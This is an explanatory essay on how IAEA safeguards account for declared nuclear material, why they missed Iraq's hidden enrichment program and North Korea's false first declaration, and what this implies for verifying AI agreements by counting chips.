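# Declared material and undeclared facilities in nuclear safeguards, and the lessons for AI chips

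## How inspectors account for declared nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Most states accept these checks under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognizes five parties (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises never to acquire such weapons and to let inspectors in. Inspection began as a kind of bookkeeping. A state declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they can count, weigh and sample. This check can confirm everything a state declared and still miss a plant that nobody declared, as became clear in 1991 with Iraq's secret weapons program. Much of the later work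 on safeguards has tried to close that gap, and anyone who hopes to verify an agreement on artificial intelligence by counting computer chips will face the same problem.

### Why inspectors follow the material

A simple fission bomb needs a few kilograms of plutonium or a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and obtaining that material is the hardest step in building one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers designing and assembling the bomb relatively simple by comparison. Baker adds that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and give off radiation.

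Neither material comes out of the ground ready for use. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction that a bomb needs, and only about 0.7% uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most modern plants do this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which passes on gas slightly richer in uranium-235. Ordinary power reactors use fuel enriched to roughly 3 to 5%, while weapon designers prefer about 90%. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) classifies uranium enriched to less than 20% as low-enriched and uranium at or above 20% as highly enriched.

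Plutonium forms inside reactors when some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and decays in two steps into plutonium-239. Spent fuel from a typical power reactor is about 1% plutonium, mixed with fission products so radioactive that workers must stay behind heavy shielding. Reprocessing dissolves that fuel and chemically separates the plutonium. Civilian programs do this to make fresh fuel, but the separated plutonium is also most of the way to a bomb. The IAEA Bulletin once described a reprocessing or enrichment plant as "a significant jump" in how usable the material is for weapons. Accounting matters most at these two kinds of plant, and it works worst at reprocessing plants.

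### What a state promises

A state without nuclear weapons meets its treaty duty by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153, its document number. In 2024, 182 states had such an agreement in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

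Under its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its own territory or anywhere else under its control. It must send the IAEA a first report listing all this material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, it must report every change in its stocks within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurs. It also provides design information for each plant, including its location, purpose, capacity, equipment layout and the flow of material through it. The full procedures start only once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so they do not cover uranium mines and ore mills.

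The stated objective is the narrower one of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use for weapons or for unknown purposes. Inspectors have no power to stop it and can only report it, ideally while other governments still have time to respond.

States also wrote several protections for themselves into the template. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can reject individual inspectors. The IAEA normally gives at least a day's notice of routine visits, and a week's for most plants, although it may make some visits unannounced. Routine inspections of a country's reactors and sealed stores may take at most an average of 50 inspector-days a year per facility. The limit that later mattered most restricts inspectors on routine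 inspections to the accounting records and to "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed in advance.

The one way past these limits is a special inspection, which the IAEA may seek if it judges that what it has learned from a state is not adequate for its task. A special inspection can cover information and places beyond the agreed ones, but the IAEA must first consult the state and needs its consent to enter a new place. If the two sides disagree, the Board of Governors (the 35 states that oversee the IAEA's work) can decide that action is essential and urgent and call on the state to comply without delay. The IAEA had held this power for two decades before it first tried to use it on an unwilling state, North Korea, after that country's false first declaration in 1992.

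### How much, and how soon

The terms "significant" and "timely" needed numerical definitions, which the 1972 text does not give. In 1977, a standing group of technical advisers proposed some as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a bomb. It includes an allowance for processing losses, so it is larger than the amount that ends up in the bomb.

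The timing goals are based on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts if it had already built the workshops and tested everything else. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary. The detection goals come from an earlier edition, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). They apply when the IAEA has not concluded that a state is free of undeclared activity.

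| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

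For uranium, the figures refer to the mass of uranium-235 in the material. A significant quantity is therefore 1,500 kg of uranium in reactor fuel enriched to 5%, but only 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

Cochran, writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks these thresholds are too high. The group estimates that a state with modest skills could get a one-kiloton explosion from 3 kg of plutonium, and a highly skilled state from 1 kg. It proposed cutting the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. Cochran also thinks the goal of detection within one month is too slow, because a state could finish before anyone noticed. Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945, according to Cochran's reconstruction, which is consistent with the IAEA's own figure of 7 to 10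 days. Cochran argues that even if detection came on time, there would be far too little time for diplomacy to work.

This criticism seems right about the arithmetic but a little unfair about the purpose. The thresholds determine how often inspectors visit and how much they measure, so tighter ones would require more inspectors. The IAEA has not always met even the current ones. FDD (2017), a Washington research institute, reports that in 2000 there were 276 facilities holding material that a state could use in a bomb without further enrichment or irradiation. Inspectors fully met the goal for quantity at 88% of them and the goal for timeliness at 85%.

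### Closing the balance

Material accountancy resembles a shop's stocktaking, and it goes in the same order.

First, the operator and the IAEA divide a plant into material balance areas. A balance area can be a whole plant or one part of it; what matters is that staff can measure everything that enters or leaves it, and can measure the stock inside when they need to. Second, the operator takes a physical inventory, which fixes the opening stock. Third, over the following months, the operator records each receipt and each shipment, with measurements to back them. Opening stock plus receipts minus shipments gives the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. Fourth, usually about once a year, the operator takes stock again. The difference between the books and this second stocktaking is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

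MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors check each of these steps themselves. They compare the plant's ledgers with the state's reports to the IAEA, weigh containers, take samples for chemical analysis and measure radiation from sealed drums. They also check whether one plant's shipments match the next plant's receipts. They cannot measure everything, so they choose items at random. Sometimes they visit several plants at once so that a state cannot move a batch from one plant to another and have it counted twice.

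With powders, liquids and gases, MUF is almost never zero, even when everyone is honest. Scales and laboratory analyses have errors, and some material sticks to the inside of pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate it. MUF can even be negative, which means that the measurements found more material than the records show. So the figure means little until someone compares it with the expected measurement error.

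A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year might open the year with 300 kg in stock, receive 8,000 kg in dissolved spent fuel, ship 7,900 kg and find 340 kg at the final stocktaking. Its MUF would be 300 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 340 = 60 kg, or seven and a half significant quantities. But if the measurements carry an error of 1%, the uncertainty on a throughput of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so measurement error alone could explain the missing 60 kg.

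The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1% when closing the material balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant. That figure is based on operating experience from the 1970s, so a modern plant may do better, but halving it would still leave an uncertainty of 40 kg, or five significant quantities. Uranium is easier to account for, with an expected uncertainty of 0.2% at an enrichment plant and 0.3% at a plant that makes uranium fuel.

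The figure is also only one standard deviation, the typical size of an honest error, so inspectors cannot accuse a state whenever the MUF is that large. If they accept a false alarm in 1% of cases and the errors follow a normal distribution, they have to ignore any MUF below about 186 kg. A state that stole 8 kg over the year would then have about a 1.3% chance of setting off the alarm, compared with 1% if it had stolen nothing. The chance of detection would reach 90% only if the state took about 290 kg.

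More frequent balances help detect a sudden theft. If the same plant closes its books every month, about 670 kg passes through between balances and the uncertainty falls to 6.7 kg. Someone who removes 8 kg in a single month then has a 13% chance of triggering the alarm, which is ten times higher than before but still low. A thief can avoid that risk by spreading the 8 kg over a year, taking two-thirds of a kilogram a month, a tenth of the monthly uncertainty. Adding the months together may not reveal the loss, because if a scale reads slightly wrong in the same direction every month, the errors accumulate instead of canceling and bring back much of the original 80 kg uncertainty. Monthly balances also depend on estimates of the material still inside the pipes and tanks, because the plant cannot stop and clean them out twelve times a year.

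Cochran reaches a similar result. A small pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year separates about 800 kg of plutonium and has a yearly inventory difference of half to one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger. Cochran concludes that a state with a large plant could divert a bomb's worth in about a month without detection, and that a state with a pilot plant would need a year. That estimate relies on the accounts alone, without the other devices that inspectors install, so it better describes the limit of accountancy than the chance that a diversion would go undetected. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, from NPEC, another Washington policy group, concludes that states should forbid such plants unless inspectors can give highly credible assurance that they would detect every significant diversion.

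### Seals, cameras and things one can count

The other devices are mostly seals and cameras. The template agreement makes accountancy the measure of "fundamental importance" and gives seals and cameras a complementary role, but in many plants inspectors rely heavily on them. Once inspectors have measured a container, they can close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace. The simplest kind has a unique number and surface markings, which inspectors check for signs of tampering. Others send a signal around a loop of optical fiber and log the time of any opening. Cameras record the room between visits. As long as the seals and the camera record stay intact, the IAEA has what it calls continuity of knowledge, which means inspectors can rely on last year's measurement without repeating it.

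When a seal breaks or a camera goes dark, inspectors can no longer rely on the earlier count and have to measure the material again. The failure alone does not show that any material is missing. For material that is hard to measure again, such as spent fuel in a welded cask, the IAEA normally uses two independent devices so that the record survives if one fails.

Seals work best on items that stay in one piece, and most reactors hold only such items. Their fuel arrives in assemblies, which are bundles of closed metal rods that workers load, move and store whole. Inspectors can identify and count every assembly, so no weighing error builds up and MUF should be exactly zero. If the books list 100 assemblies and the storage pool holds 99, either someone has made a clerical mistake or an assembly is gone, and inspectors can find out which.

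A state could replace a real assembly with a dummy, so inspectors also test a random selection with radiation detectors. One assembly from a common type of power reactor yields about 5 kg of plutonium, according to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimate that Cochran quotes, so a state would need two of them for a significant quantity. If it replaces two out of 100 with dummies and the detector recognizes every dummy, testing 30 assemblies gives inspectors about an even chance of finding at least one, and testing 69 gives them a 90% chance. Inspectors can reach whatever level of confidence they want by testing more assemblies, but at the reprocessing plant, extra sampling can't correct for an instrument that is off by 1%.

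### Correct and complete

Everything so far concerns material that a state has declared. A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Accountancy is a good test of correctness but a very weak test of completeness. Every term in the material balance equation comes from a balance area in a declared plant, so a hidden plant doesn't change any of them. If a state mines its own uranium and sends some of it straight to a secret enrichment plant, every declared balance can still close.

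Declared plants can also do undeclared work. An analysis by Marvin Miller, which Cochran reproduces, describes how the operator of a centrifuge plant could understate its capacity, feed in undeclared uranium after inspectors leave, and remove the extra product before they return. Miller judged that the procedures of the time could not detect this. The extra product would be low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, but a secret plant starting with it would need far fewer centrifuges to make weapons-grade material.

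The agreements legally covered undeclared as well as declared material from the start. INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, and the IAEA reads that scope as "not limited to the nuclear material declared by a State". Inspections were narrower in practice. In a paper for its 1989 General Conference, the IAEA described its inspection goals as mainly accountancy goals, "to be able to confirm that the records at a facility are correct", along with a goal for doing the work on time.

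The agreement's own terms are part of the explanation. The state supplied the list of places to inspect, routine access was limited to agreed points, and provisions throughout the document required inspections to avoid hampering a country's nuclear industry. An inspector who suspected a building across the road had no routine way to enter it, and a special inspection came close to a public accusation. It is hard to say how far the text forced this narrow practice and how far the IAEA and its member states found it comfortable. Inspectors could start asking whether a state's declaration was complete without any change to the agreement's wording on scope.

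Inspectors began looking for undeclared nuclear material and facilities after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. According to Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), the most significant changes to the safeguards system came after 1991 and included changes to both the philosophy of verification and inspectors' work in the field. The Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement, later gave the IAEA wider powers to look for what states had not declared. The IAEA still draws separate conclusions about declared and undeclared material. For 2024, Nuclear Engineering International reports, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For 61 others that also had the protocol in force, it could reach that conclusion only for declared material. The 45 states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol are not eligible for the broader conclusion.

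### The units of an AI agreement

An AI chip is a processor built for the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Chips differ in power, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. An AI data center houses these chips, often many thousands of them, and supplies their electricity and cooling. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an agreement would restrict or monitor the training of a model. Some researchers propose counting chips for much the same reason that inspectors count plutonium. As Baker notes, training on an industrial scale depends on thousands of highly specialized chips, and inspectors can find and check chips far more easily than software.

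## Iraq's secret program beside inspected buildings

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. Through the 1980s, IAEA inspectors came twice a year and found no nuclear material missing. During those years Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium and design a bomb, and it began that work at the research center the inspectors visited.

### Four places at Tuwaitha

The center of Iraq's secret program was Tuwaitha, just south of Baghdad. Iraq had declared four facilities there: the Soviet-built IRT-5000 research reactor, the smaller French-built Tammuz-2 reactor, a small laboratory for making fuel, and a storage building. Thorne (1992), who led one of the postwar inspection teams, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these took up not much more than a quarter of the site. The rest of the site held hundreds of buildings, and every part of the weapons program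 started in them, according to a safeguards veteran in *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, a recorded discussion from PNNL, an American government laboratory.

Inspectors came in April and November and mostly counted reactor fuel, some of which was highly enriched uranium. Jacques Baute, an IAEA inspector who later worked on Iraq, points out in PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards* that Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other work between visits.

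Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that escorts led inspectors along set paths that avoided the secret buildings, and that staff spent days rehearsing answers to likely questions. The Middle East Policy Council, which reports his account, adds that Iraq knew the inspection procedures well because an Iraqi physicist had served as an IAEA inspector. The IAEA learned only after the war, from aerial photographs, that Tuwaitha had many buildings its inspectors had never entered.

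On November 27, 1990, almost four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that its inspectors had just visited Iraq and could account for all material under safeguards. A British minister repeated this to Parliament a week later (Hansard, 1990). The statement was true, but people took it to mean more than it did. For example, a contributor to the London Review of Books (1991) cited it when asking whether the Tuwaitha reactors had posed any threat to the Allied forces that bombed them.

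### How to enrich uranium with a magnet

In June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a large French-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha, shortly before it was due to start. Later that year, the Iraqi leadership decided to develop uranium enrichment and to keep any work outside safeguards completely secret, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997). Albright, who took part in the inspections, reports that the program's head, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, said it could not have gone ahead without the attack.

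Iraq eventually tried at least five enrichment methods. Its first choice was electromagnetic isotope separation, or EMIS, which sorts atoms by weight. Operators heat a uranium compound in a vacuum chamber and knock an electron off each uranium atom, turning it into an electrically charged ion. A high voltage pulls the ions into a beam, and a large magnet bends the beam. Uranium-238 ions are slightly heavier than uranium-235 ions, so they swing slightly wider and land in a different collector.

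The radius of an ion's path is

r = (1/B) × √(2mV/q)

where B is the strength of the magnetic field, m the ion's mass, V the voltage and q the charge. Everything except the mass is the same for both kinds of uranium, so the ratio of the two radii is √(238/235), or about 1.0064. Iraq's main production machine had a radius of 1.2 meters. After half a circle, the two beams in such a machine are about 15 millimeters apart.

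That is enough to separate them, but very little uranium gets through. Albright calculates that at the performance Iraq was aiming for, one machine would collect about 2 kg of uranium a month, only 14 grams of it uranium-235. Seventy machines would collect almost 12 kg of uranium-235 a year, in uranium enriched to about 18%. Another 20 smaller machines would then raise the enrichment to 93%. All 90 machines together would make about 13 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, a little less than the 15 kg Iraq had set as its first goal.

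Iraq chose to build this plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad. A Yugoslav firm put up the buildings under a contract signed in 1987. Iraqi builders then used the same plans for a twin at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km northwest of Baghdad, so that one plant might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the other.

### Why nobody expected it

American engineers had used EMIS to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and the United States gave it up soon after the war for a cheaper process. The machines are huge and need a great deal of electricity and labor. Intelligence agencies doubted that any country would go back to such a method and assumed they would notice if one did. Davis and Kay, who both served on the inspection teams, call this a major intelligence error, shared by governments, the IAEA and independent experts, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). They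 report that some specialists still found Iraq's use of EMIS hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover the program.

The choice made sense for Iraq. The United States had declassified much of the technology. The main equipment for the early machines was not on export-control lists, and Iraqi factories could make much of it. The magnets don't move, which suited engineers who had little experience with fast-moving machinery, and a breakdown in one separator doesn't stop the others. Iraq also had spare hydroelectric power. It did need European foundries to cast the magnets' large iron cores, but it ordered them in a rough form that would not raise suspicion and finished them in its own workshops. Thorne objects to calling the method "obsolete", because computers and decades of work on particle accelerators had made it far more practical for a state that did not mind the expense.

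The skeptics were still partly right, because the machines worked badly. By the time of the war, Tarmiya had 8 of its planned 90 separators. In their best month, November 1990, they produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4%. Albright estimates that this was about 5% of what they should have produced. In almost three years, Tarmiya and the experimental machines at Tuwaitha together made about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium and almost no highly enriched uranium.

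Estimates of how close Iraq had come to a bomb fell as inspectors read more of its records. In 1992, Davis and Kay put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one. Albright thinks Tarmiya could not have produced its first 15 kg before 1992 if fed low-enriched uranium, or before mid-1993 if fed natural uranium, and that a further delay of a year or two was likely. Part of the difference comes from a misunderstanding of the 35% "availability" that Iraqi engineers reported for their experimental machines. Inspectors took it to mean that the machines ran at full output 35% of the time, but it meant the share of each run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected.

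### Centrifuges, bomb design and the size of the program

In 1987 a second group of scientists moved to Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, and began working on gas centrifuges. German experts sold the group classified drawings, technical reports and finished parts, and by July 1990 it was running a single test centrifuge with uranium gas. The declared plan was for 1,000 centrifuges to make 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year by 1994, but the head of the program later told Albright that 1997 or 1998 was more realistic. Iraq dropped gaseous diffusion in 1989, took chemical enrichment only as far as the laboratory, and made little progress with laser enrichment.

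Centrifuges were much harder to hide than EMIS because Iraq had to shop for them abroad. The *Sunday Times* of London reported a centrifuge factory in December 1990, a month before the bombing began. The South China Morning Post's *Slice of Life* column has since reprinted the story.

The table lists the main sites, with details from Albright, Thorne and FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the inspectors' reports to the Security Council.

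| Site | Secret work | When Iraq admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Research on enrichment; plutonium separation | July 1991 |
| Tarmiya | EMIS plant, 8 separators running | July 1991 |
| Ash Sharqat | Twin of Tarmiya, 80–90% built, no separators yet | July 1991 |
| Al Jesira | Uranium compounds to feed the separators | July 1991 |
| Al Furat | Centrifuge factory, under construction | July 1991 |
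| Al Atheer | Design and production of the bomb itself | October 1991 |
| Rashdiya | Centrifuge development | After August 1995 |

The number of sites depends on what one counts. *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, lists destroyed facilities at seven sites. Thorne's map from early 1992 shows 19 sites, including uranium mines, workshops and test ranges for explosives. It omits Rashdiya because inspectors did not yet know what it was.

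The sources disagree more sharply about money. Davis and Kay estimate that the whole program cost $5–10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that Tarmiya alone cost $2–3 billion. Albright puts all five enrichment methods together at more than $1 billion. He cites an Iraqi document that priced the buildings at Tarmiya at about $110 million, and the chemical recovery buildings and power supply at another $55 million. Some of the gap exists because the price of the buildings excludes the separators. But Albright's minimum for all the enrichment work is at most half of what Davis and Kay give for one plant. His lower figures are probably closer for enrichment, because he wrote later and had far more Iraqi documents. Neither source includes the calculation behind its total.

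### Powers that came from a ceasefire

Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991. On April 3 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare everything related to nuclear weapons and give it up. Iraq accepted three days later. The IAEA set up an Action Team for the nuclear work, with support from a new UN commission.

The team could go anywhere in Iraq at any time, without notice. It could question anyone, demand any document, use any equipment and stop traffic in or out of a site. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the team, considers this one of the most intrusive inspection regimes ever imposed on a defeated state. Baute calls the terms "dream conditions" and thinks that no state would accept them in a treaty. He says that even the reforms that followed give inspectors far weaker powers. In practice, the teams had no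 armed escort and worked among Iraqi security forces, so they often had to negotiate for access they were already entitled to.

The teams also had intelligence from governments, including satellite pictures and reports from agents, and the United States briefed inspectors in Bahrain before they flew into Iraq. Before the war, the IAEA's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

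### From a false declaration to a convoy of magnets

In its first declaration, on April 18, Iraq said it had no material usable in weapons. This was untrue, because Tuwaitha held highly enriched fuel that the IAEA had been counting for years. A second declaration, on April 27, listed the safeguarded material, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a plant at Al Qaim that produced uranium concentrate. It omitted every other site in the table above.

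The first team arrived in mid-May and split in two. One group looked for the reactor fuel and soon found most of it. At the height of the bombing, Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated fuel to pits in farmland, and they readily showed inspectors where it was. The other group searched the ruins of Tuwaitha for signs of secret work and found stripped buildings, burned records and rubble brought in from elsewhere.

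This team also visited Tarmiya. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission had hit the largest building there. Hundreds of people then rushed to remove equipment, which persuaded the Americans that the site was important. Iraq said the site was a factory for electrical transformers, but inspectors saw that 132 one-megawatt transformers supplied a single hall, 80 by 120 meters, far more than such a factory could need. They took photographs and left without getting an explanation for the extra power.

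The explanation came from outside the inspection team. While the team was still in Iraq, an electrical engineer fled the country and said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) project. Veterans of the wartime American program studied the photographs of Tarmiya. Satellite images showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors left and loading them onto trucks.

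A second team went to find the discs, which were parts of the magnets. On June 23 guards kept the team out of a military camp at Abu Ghraib, where inspectors could hear heavy machinery moving inside. When Iraq let them in three days later, the camp was empty. On June 28 inspectors arrived without warning at another camp, near Fallujah. Guards refused to let them in but allowed some of them to climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove around the camp, caught up with the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi security men fired at them.

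On July 7, after the photographs and with the Security Council threatening tougher measures, Iraq admitted to EMIS, centrifuge and chemical enrichment and to separating plutonium. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported to the IAEA, some imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some extracted from phosphate in Iraq. Full safeguards do not apply to unrefined uranium, but Iraq had turned some of this stock into metal and into feed for its separators.

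Iraq still denied that it had been designing a bomb. In September, acting on American intelligence, a sixth inspection team raided two office buildings in Baghdad before dawn. According to Kelley, about 90% of its members were American, and many read Arabic. Iraqi officials took back most of the papers from the first building, kept them for about six hours and, as they later admitted, removed those on weapon design. At the second building the team refused to hand anything over, and Iraq held the team in the parking lot for four days. Inspectors had meanwhile smuggled out two progress reports. One described work on the explosives, firing system and neutron source of an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the uranium from all sides. In October Iraq admitted the weapons research and then the purpose of Al Atheer.

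Inspectors paid Rashdiya a cursory visit in the summer of 1991, and defectors identified it that year, but Iraq kept denying its importance. Iraq also denied its laser work until 1994. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the general who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than half a million pages of hidden documents and told the truth about Rashdiya. Until then, inspectors had not understood what they had seen at the site, despite four years in the country and the right to go anywhere.

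### The plan to take the reactor fuel

Kamel's defection also exposed a plan that concerned declared material. In mid-August 1990, two weeks after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders realized that their own enrichment plants would not produce a bomb in time. Kamel ordered the program to take the safeguarded reactor fuel and build one within six months. Albright lists what Iraq had:

| Reactor | Condition of fuel | Enrichment | Uranium | Elements |
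|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tammuz-2 | Fresh | 93% | 0.4 kg | 1 |
| Tammuz-2 | Lightly irradiated | 93% | 11.9 kg | 38 |
| IRT-5000 | Fresh | 80% | 13.7 kg | 68 |
| IRT-5000 | Highly irradiated | 80% | 13.5 kg | 68 |

The fuel held 39.5 kg of highly enriched uranium containing about 33 kg of uranium-235, or 1.3 significant quantities. These weights are from before irradiation, so the true amount was a little smaller. The fresh fuel alone contained about 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity. This may be why inspectors came only every six months, despite the one-month goal for a full significant quantity.

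The work had three parts. Project 601 would dissolve the fuel and extract the uranium in a shielded building at Tuwaitha that France had supplied for handling radioactive material. Project 602 would turn the uranium into metal pieces of about 250 grams each. The centrifuge group would build a cascade of about 50 machines at Rashdiya to enrich the Soviet-supplied uranium to 93%.

The centrifuges were the weakest part. In December 1990 the centrifuge group hoped to start feeding in gas the following July, and would then need another three to six months. Only about 20 of its 50 rotors were good enough, and the trade embargo blocked replacements. Hamza said the bomb designers therefore worked out how to use uranium enriched to less than 90% without enriching it further. Albright thinks Iraq could probably have made only one bomb, because melting down so many small pieces of metal would have wasted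 a lot of uranium.

According to the Middle East Policy Council, Iraqi officials later told inspectors that they had planned to seize the fuel after the November 1990 inspection and have the metal ready by April 1991. Inspectors usually returned in April. The inspection schedule affected the timing, but it is uncertain how much, because the extraction plant was not ready until mid-January and Iraq could not have started much sooner anyway.

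Iraq would probably have missed the deadline. It planned to process one element a day, beginning with the fresh and lightly irradiated fuel. If it had started on January 17, it would have finished those 107 elements in early May and all 175 in July. An IAEA inspector told Albright that Iraq could have dissolved the fuel faster, though later steps might still have caused delays. On the planned schedule, inspectors arriving in April would have found dozens of elements missing.

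The bomb itself would not have been ready by then, because Iraq had yet to finish the explosive lenses and the neutron source. Iraq was therefore not the fully prepared state that the IAEA assumes in its conversion times. The Action Team concluded that six months had never been realistic, and several inspectors thought that Iraq might have succeeded between the middle and the end of 1991. If so, an April inspection, or Iraq's refusal to allow it, would have raised the alarm two to eight months before Iraq had a weapon.

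The bombing began on January 17, 1991, just as Project 601 was ready to run, and destroyed the building. By then Iraq had cut the aluminum ends off one fuel element. After the war, the IAEA accounted for all the safeguarded fuel, and the last of it left Iraq in February 1994.

It is still disputed whether Iraq had always meant to take safeguarded material. Iraq said the idea came only after the invasion of Kuwait. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) gives this some support. If Iraq had always planned to make a bomb from reactor fuel by 1991, it should have begun work on a suitable missile long before August 1990, and it apparently had not. Albright is more suspicious. An Iraqi study from 1987 proposed to speed up production at Tarmiya with 1.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.5%. Iraq owned 1.77 tonnes enriched to 2.6%, bought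 from Italy and under safeguards, though the study's author denied knowing about it. The match is too close to dismiss easily, but Iraq never diverted the Italian uranium, and the same records suggest it hoped to buy some elsewhere.

### Plutonium from an inspected reactor

Iraq used one inspected facility for secret work before 1991. In 1988, chemists at Tuwaitha took one used fuel element from the Soviet-built reactor, dissolved it and recovered 2.26 grams of plutonium. The IAEA had agreed to exempt this element from safeguards. Iraq then made fuel from undeclared natural uranium, irradiated it in the same reactor and separated another 2.7 grams. This clearly violated its safeguards agreement. Davis and Kay say Iraq put the uranium into a model fuel bundle meant only for display.

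The plutonium totaled about 5 grams by Albright's figures and 6 by Thorne's, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity. Iraq was practicing the chemistry, and inspectors found no sign that it was secretly building a larger separation plant. The method is more troubling than the amount, because every declared fuel element was still in its place and the fuel count balanced while the reactor irradiated undeclared uranium.

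### Whether accountancy failed

Nuclear accountancy kept track of Iraq's declared fuel, though people often sum up the Iraq case by saying that accountancy failed. Inspectors could account for the fuel in November 1990 and again after the war, and Iraq's scientists had to plan around the next count. It is harder to say whether accountancy deterred Iraq. Iraq paid for enrichment plants for a decade while usable uranium sat in its reactor fuel, which suggests that the inspections had some effect. But Iraq wanted more than one bomb, so it needed the plants anyway, and once it expected a war, it ordered the fuel taken despite the inspections.

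Iraq had declared no material at Tarmiya and the other hidden plants, so inspectors had nothing to check there through material accountancy. The secret plutonium is the closest to a real failure of accountancy, since inspectors were visiting the reactor that produced it. But counting the fuel more carefully would not have helped. Inspectors would have needed to watch what went into the reactor between visits or look inside the laboratory where the chemists worked.

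So the criticism applies better to the decision to check only what Iraq had declared. Baute blames governments as much as the IAEA for that decision, because they had built the system on the assumption that a state that signed the treaty would keep its word. Davis and Kay note that the IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but that no member state is on record as requesting one in Iraq or offering evidence for one. According to Kelley, however, the United States knew before the war that the fertilizer plant at Al Qaim was producing uranium, and the IAEA did not. Baute thinks that questions about Iraq's centrifuge purchases could have revealed part of the program even under the old rules, but that uncovering all of it required wider rights of access.

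Better sharing of information might have been enough to start with for centrifuges and Al Qaim. Tarmiya is a harder case because American analysts took it for a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory during the war. Even a government willing to share everything would have sent inspectors there to look for the wrong thing.

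## North Korea's false first declaration in 1992

Iraq had hidden whole plants beside inspected buildings. A year after Iraq's defeat, North Korea let inspectors in and showed them its plutonium plant, but it gave a false account of what it had already made there.

### The first inventory

Suppose a state has separated 10 kg of plutonium before inspectors first arrive, but declares only 2 kg. Inspectors weigh the 2 kg, confirm the amount and record it as the opening stock. Every later material balance can then close while the other 8 kg, one significant quantity, remains permanently unrecorded. Inspectors therefore have to work out how much plutonium the plants could have made since they started running, how much they actually made, and whether the declaration matches.

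Checking whether a declaration is complete is partly detective work, and the state holds most of the evidence. According to an article in the IAEA Bulletin, nobody can check completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the government concerned.

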